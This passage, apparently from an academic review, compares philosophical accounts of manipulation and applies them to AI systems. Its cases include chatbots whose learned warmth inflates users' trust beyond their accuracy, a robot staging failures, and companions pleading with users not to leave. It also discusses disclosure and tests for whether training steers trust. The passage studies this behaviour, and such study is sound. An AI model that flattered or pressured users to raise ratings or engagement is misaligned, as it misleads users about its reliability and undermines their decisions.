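Klenk thinks the fault in manipulation is indifference to whether people are shown good reasons. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method wasn't chosen to show the person good reasons. A fraudster who poses as a child in distress doesn't particularly need to deceive the parent, and would use any method that worked. The account can also apply to a machine without intentions if we ask what function a feature serves. A recommender functions manipulatively if it offers another video because the offer keeps people watching.

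El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and manipulation causes it even when things turn out well. Outcome harm can follow even from good reasoning, as in their example of someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

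The table applies these accounts to five cases. The verdicts are interpretations, since the definitions leave room for argument.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues (2023) | Klenk | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth learned from ratings makes a user overrate advice | Only if someone intended it and she can't easily see its effect | Incentive and harm, intent unclear, partly covert | Manipulation, if the warmth is there to win ratings | Harm in process and outcome |
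| The user sees a good, accurate record | No | Persuasion, because it is open | No, if the aim is to inform her | No process harm, though some advice will still be wrong |
| Warmth corrects a doubter | Same as the first case | Same as the first case, without the harm | Depends on why the warmth is there | Some process harm, good outcome |
| A robot stages failures | Yes | Incentive, intent and covertness, but probably no harm | Yes, if it chose the method only because it works | Process harm, good outcome |
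| A companion begs the user to stay | No, if she sees what it is doing | Persuasion if she willingly agrees, coercion if she doesn't | Yes | Process harm, and the outcome depends on the user |

The accounts disagree most about whether manipulation must be intentional and whether it can be open. Requiring intention is a serious drawback when influence emerges from training, because nobody may have intended it. Klenk gives a similar example, in which a company's software automatically adopts whichever page layout sells most. If that layout tricks people, nobody intended the trick, but the company didn't care how it made the sales.

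The last row is a problem for accounts that require manipulation to be covert, because the companions in De Freitas and colleagues' study pleaded openly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't, but coercion seems too strong a word for a chatbot's plea. Susser and colleagues would say that a companion that pleads openly has tried to manipulate the user and failed to hide it, which leaves them without a term for an open plea that works.

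Klenk's account handles the row more naturally, but Klenk acknowledges a weakness in it. A language model produces text by prediction and may never choose its words to show anyone good reasons. All its influence could then count as manipulative, and the term would no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones. Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had been trying to reveal reasons. The calibration test can make that comparison more exact. A chatbot trying to show the teacher good reasons would have told her that it is right about investments 70% of the time. The 20-point gap between that figure and her estimate is some indication of how little her accuracy mattered in its training.

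Scholars also disagree about what manipulation damages. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher might even increase a student's autonomy by manipulating the student into taking a class that opens up new careers. For a chatbot, the evidence would have to come from what users can still do. A person who has handed over her investment decisions but could take them back tomorrow has lost less autonomy than one who no longer feels able to choose a fund without asking the chatbot.

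### Does disclosure cure the fault?

If manipulation has to be hidden, telling people about it should end it. Susser and colleagues reason that once someone knows about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. A chatbot could, for example, tell users that its developer made it friendly to keep them coming back. Gabriel and colleagues suggest training assistants to say when and how they are trying to influence a user's behaviour.

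The calibration test is stricter. Suppose the notice lowers the user's estimate from 90% to 80%. She now expects to gain 2 points by accepting, so she still accepts and still loses 2 points on average, even though she is better informed. To change her decision, the notice would have to bring her estimate below 75%, and a notice about friendliness may not do that. A notice that said "on questions like this, I am right about 70% of the time" would be more likely to, because it gives her the figure she needs.

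Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove its effect, either. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which may attract even buyers who know why the smell is there. Another example is a subscription that is easy to start but so exhausting to cancel that the customer gives up, despite seeing the obstacle. Similarly, the teacher may know that a chatbot has no feelings to hurt and still find it hard to refuse.

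A disclosure can be true and still mislead if it is incomplete. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant that tells a user it is working for her health, but not that it is also working to keep her engaged. She would trust it less if she knew about the second aim. They conclude that transparency supports rational persuasion only when it is full.

Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if an influence stops being manipulation once it is in the open, the people being influenced become responsible for preventing manipulation by learning to spot it. With a chatbot this would be a heavy burden, because the user would need to keep discounting its warmth throughout months of conversation. Disclosure is still useful because it gives people a chance to refuse and gives auditors a claim to check.

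It is also difficult to establish whether an influence is hidden. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is operating, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Asking users whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. Measuring how reliable they think the system is avoids this problem, because it doesn't require them to notice any influence.

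### Steering without a trust variable

One might object that a chatbot with no component labelled "trust" has no representation of trust and so can't steer it.

Dezfouli and colleagues' artificial trustee, which had no such component either, is a counterexample. Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain why such cases may be common. An AI system may not represent a person's beliefs, her preferences and the system itself as separate things, as people do. Its planning might then not look like an attempt to change anyone's mind, even if that is the result.

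Causal influence diagrams can show whether a system has an incentive to steer a user's state. They have arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward. The system has an incentive to control something if at least one path from its actions to its reward runs through it. For a chatbot scored on ratings, one path might run from a warm reply to higher trust, and from higher trust to a better rating. This path depends on users and the training setup, so it exists whether or not the chatbot represents trust.

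An incentive alone doesn't show that the system is steering. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little training or data, and that it may behave manipulatively without one, for instance by imitating manipulative characters in novels. A warm chatbot might therefore be in any of several positions:

- **By-product.** It learned a warm manner from human writing, and the manner happens to raise trust. It affects trust but isn't steering it.
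- **Selected.** Training strengthened the warm manner because users who trusted the chatbot gave it higher ratings. The training process has steered trust, although the chatbot treats every user alike.
- **Adaptive.** The chatbot changes its manner according to how each user is responding, in ways that raise its reward. This is steering in the full sense, and it comes closest to what Carroll, Chan and colleagues mean by intent.

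Experiments could distinguish these cases. To separate a by-product from selection, a developer could train a second copy on ratings of each reply from people who don't know the chatbot and have no history with it. If that copy is equally warm, users' growing trust probably wasn't the reason training rewarded warmth. To test for adaptation, researchers could make warmth lower simulated users' trust and see whether the chatbot becomes cooler. If a system adjusts whenever its effect on people changes, it is behaving as a planner would, regardless of what its internal numbers mean.

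Some researchers look for intent in a model's written reasoning instead, as Yue and colleagues did when scoring praise and empathy in *CogManip*. This separates purposeful flattery from habitual flattery. But it works only if the reasoning is available and reflects the model's actual aims, and it would miss a chatbot that had learned to flatter without reasoning about it.

Which of these positions the chatbot is in matters for deciding what to fix and whom to hold responsible, though it makes no difference to the user who loses 2 points on average. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers. A developer who finds that warmth makes users trust the chatbot more than its accuracy warrants, and changes nothing because the ratings are good, has made a decision about users' trust even if the model has no variable for that trust.
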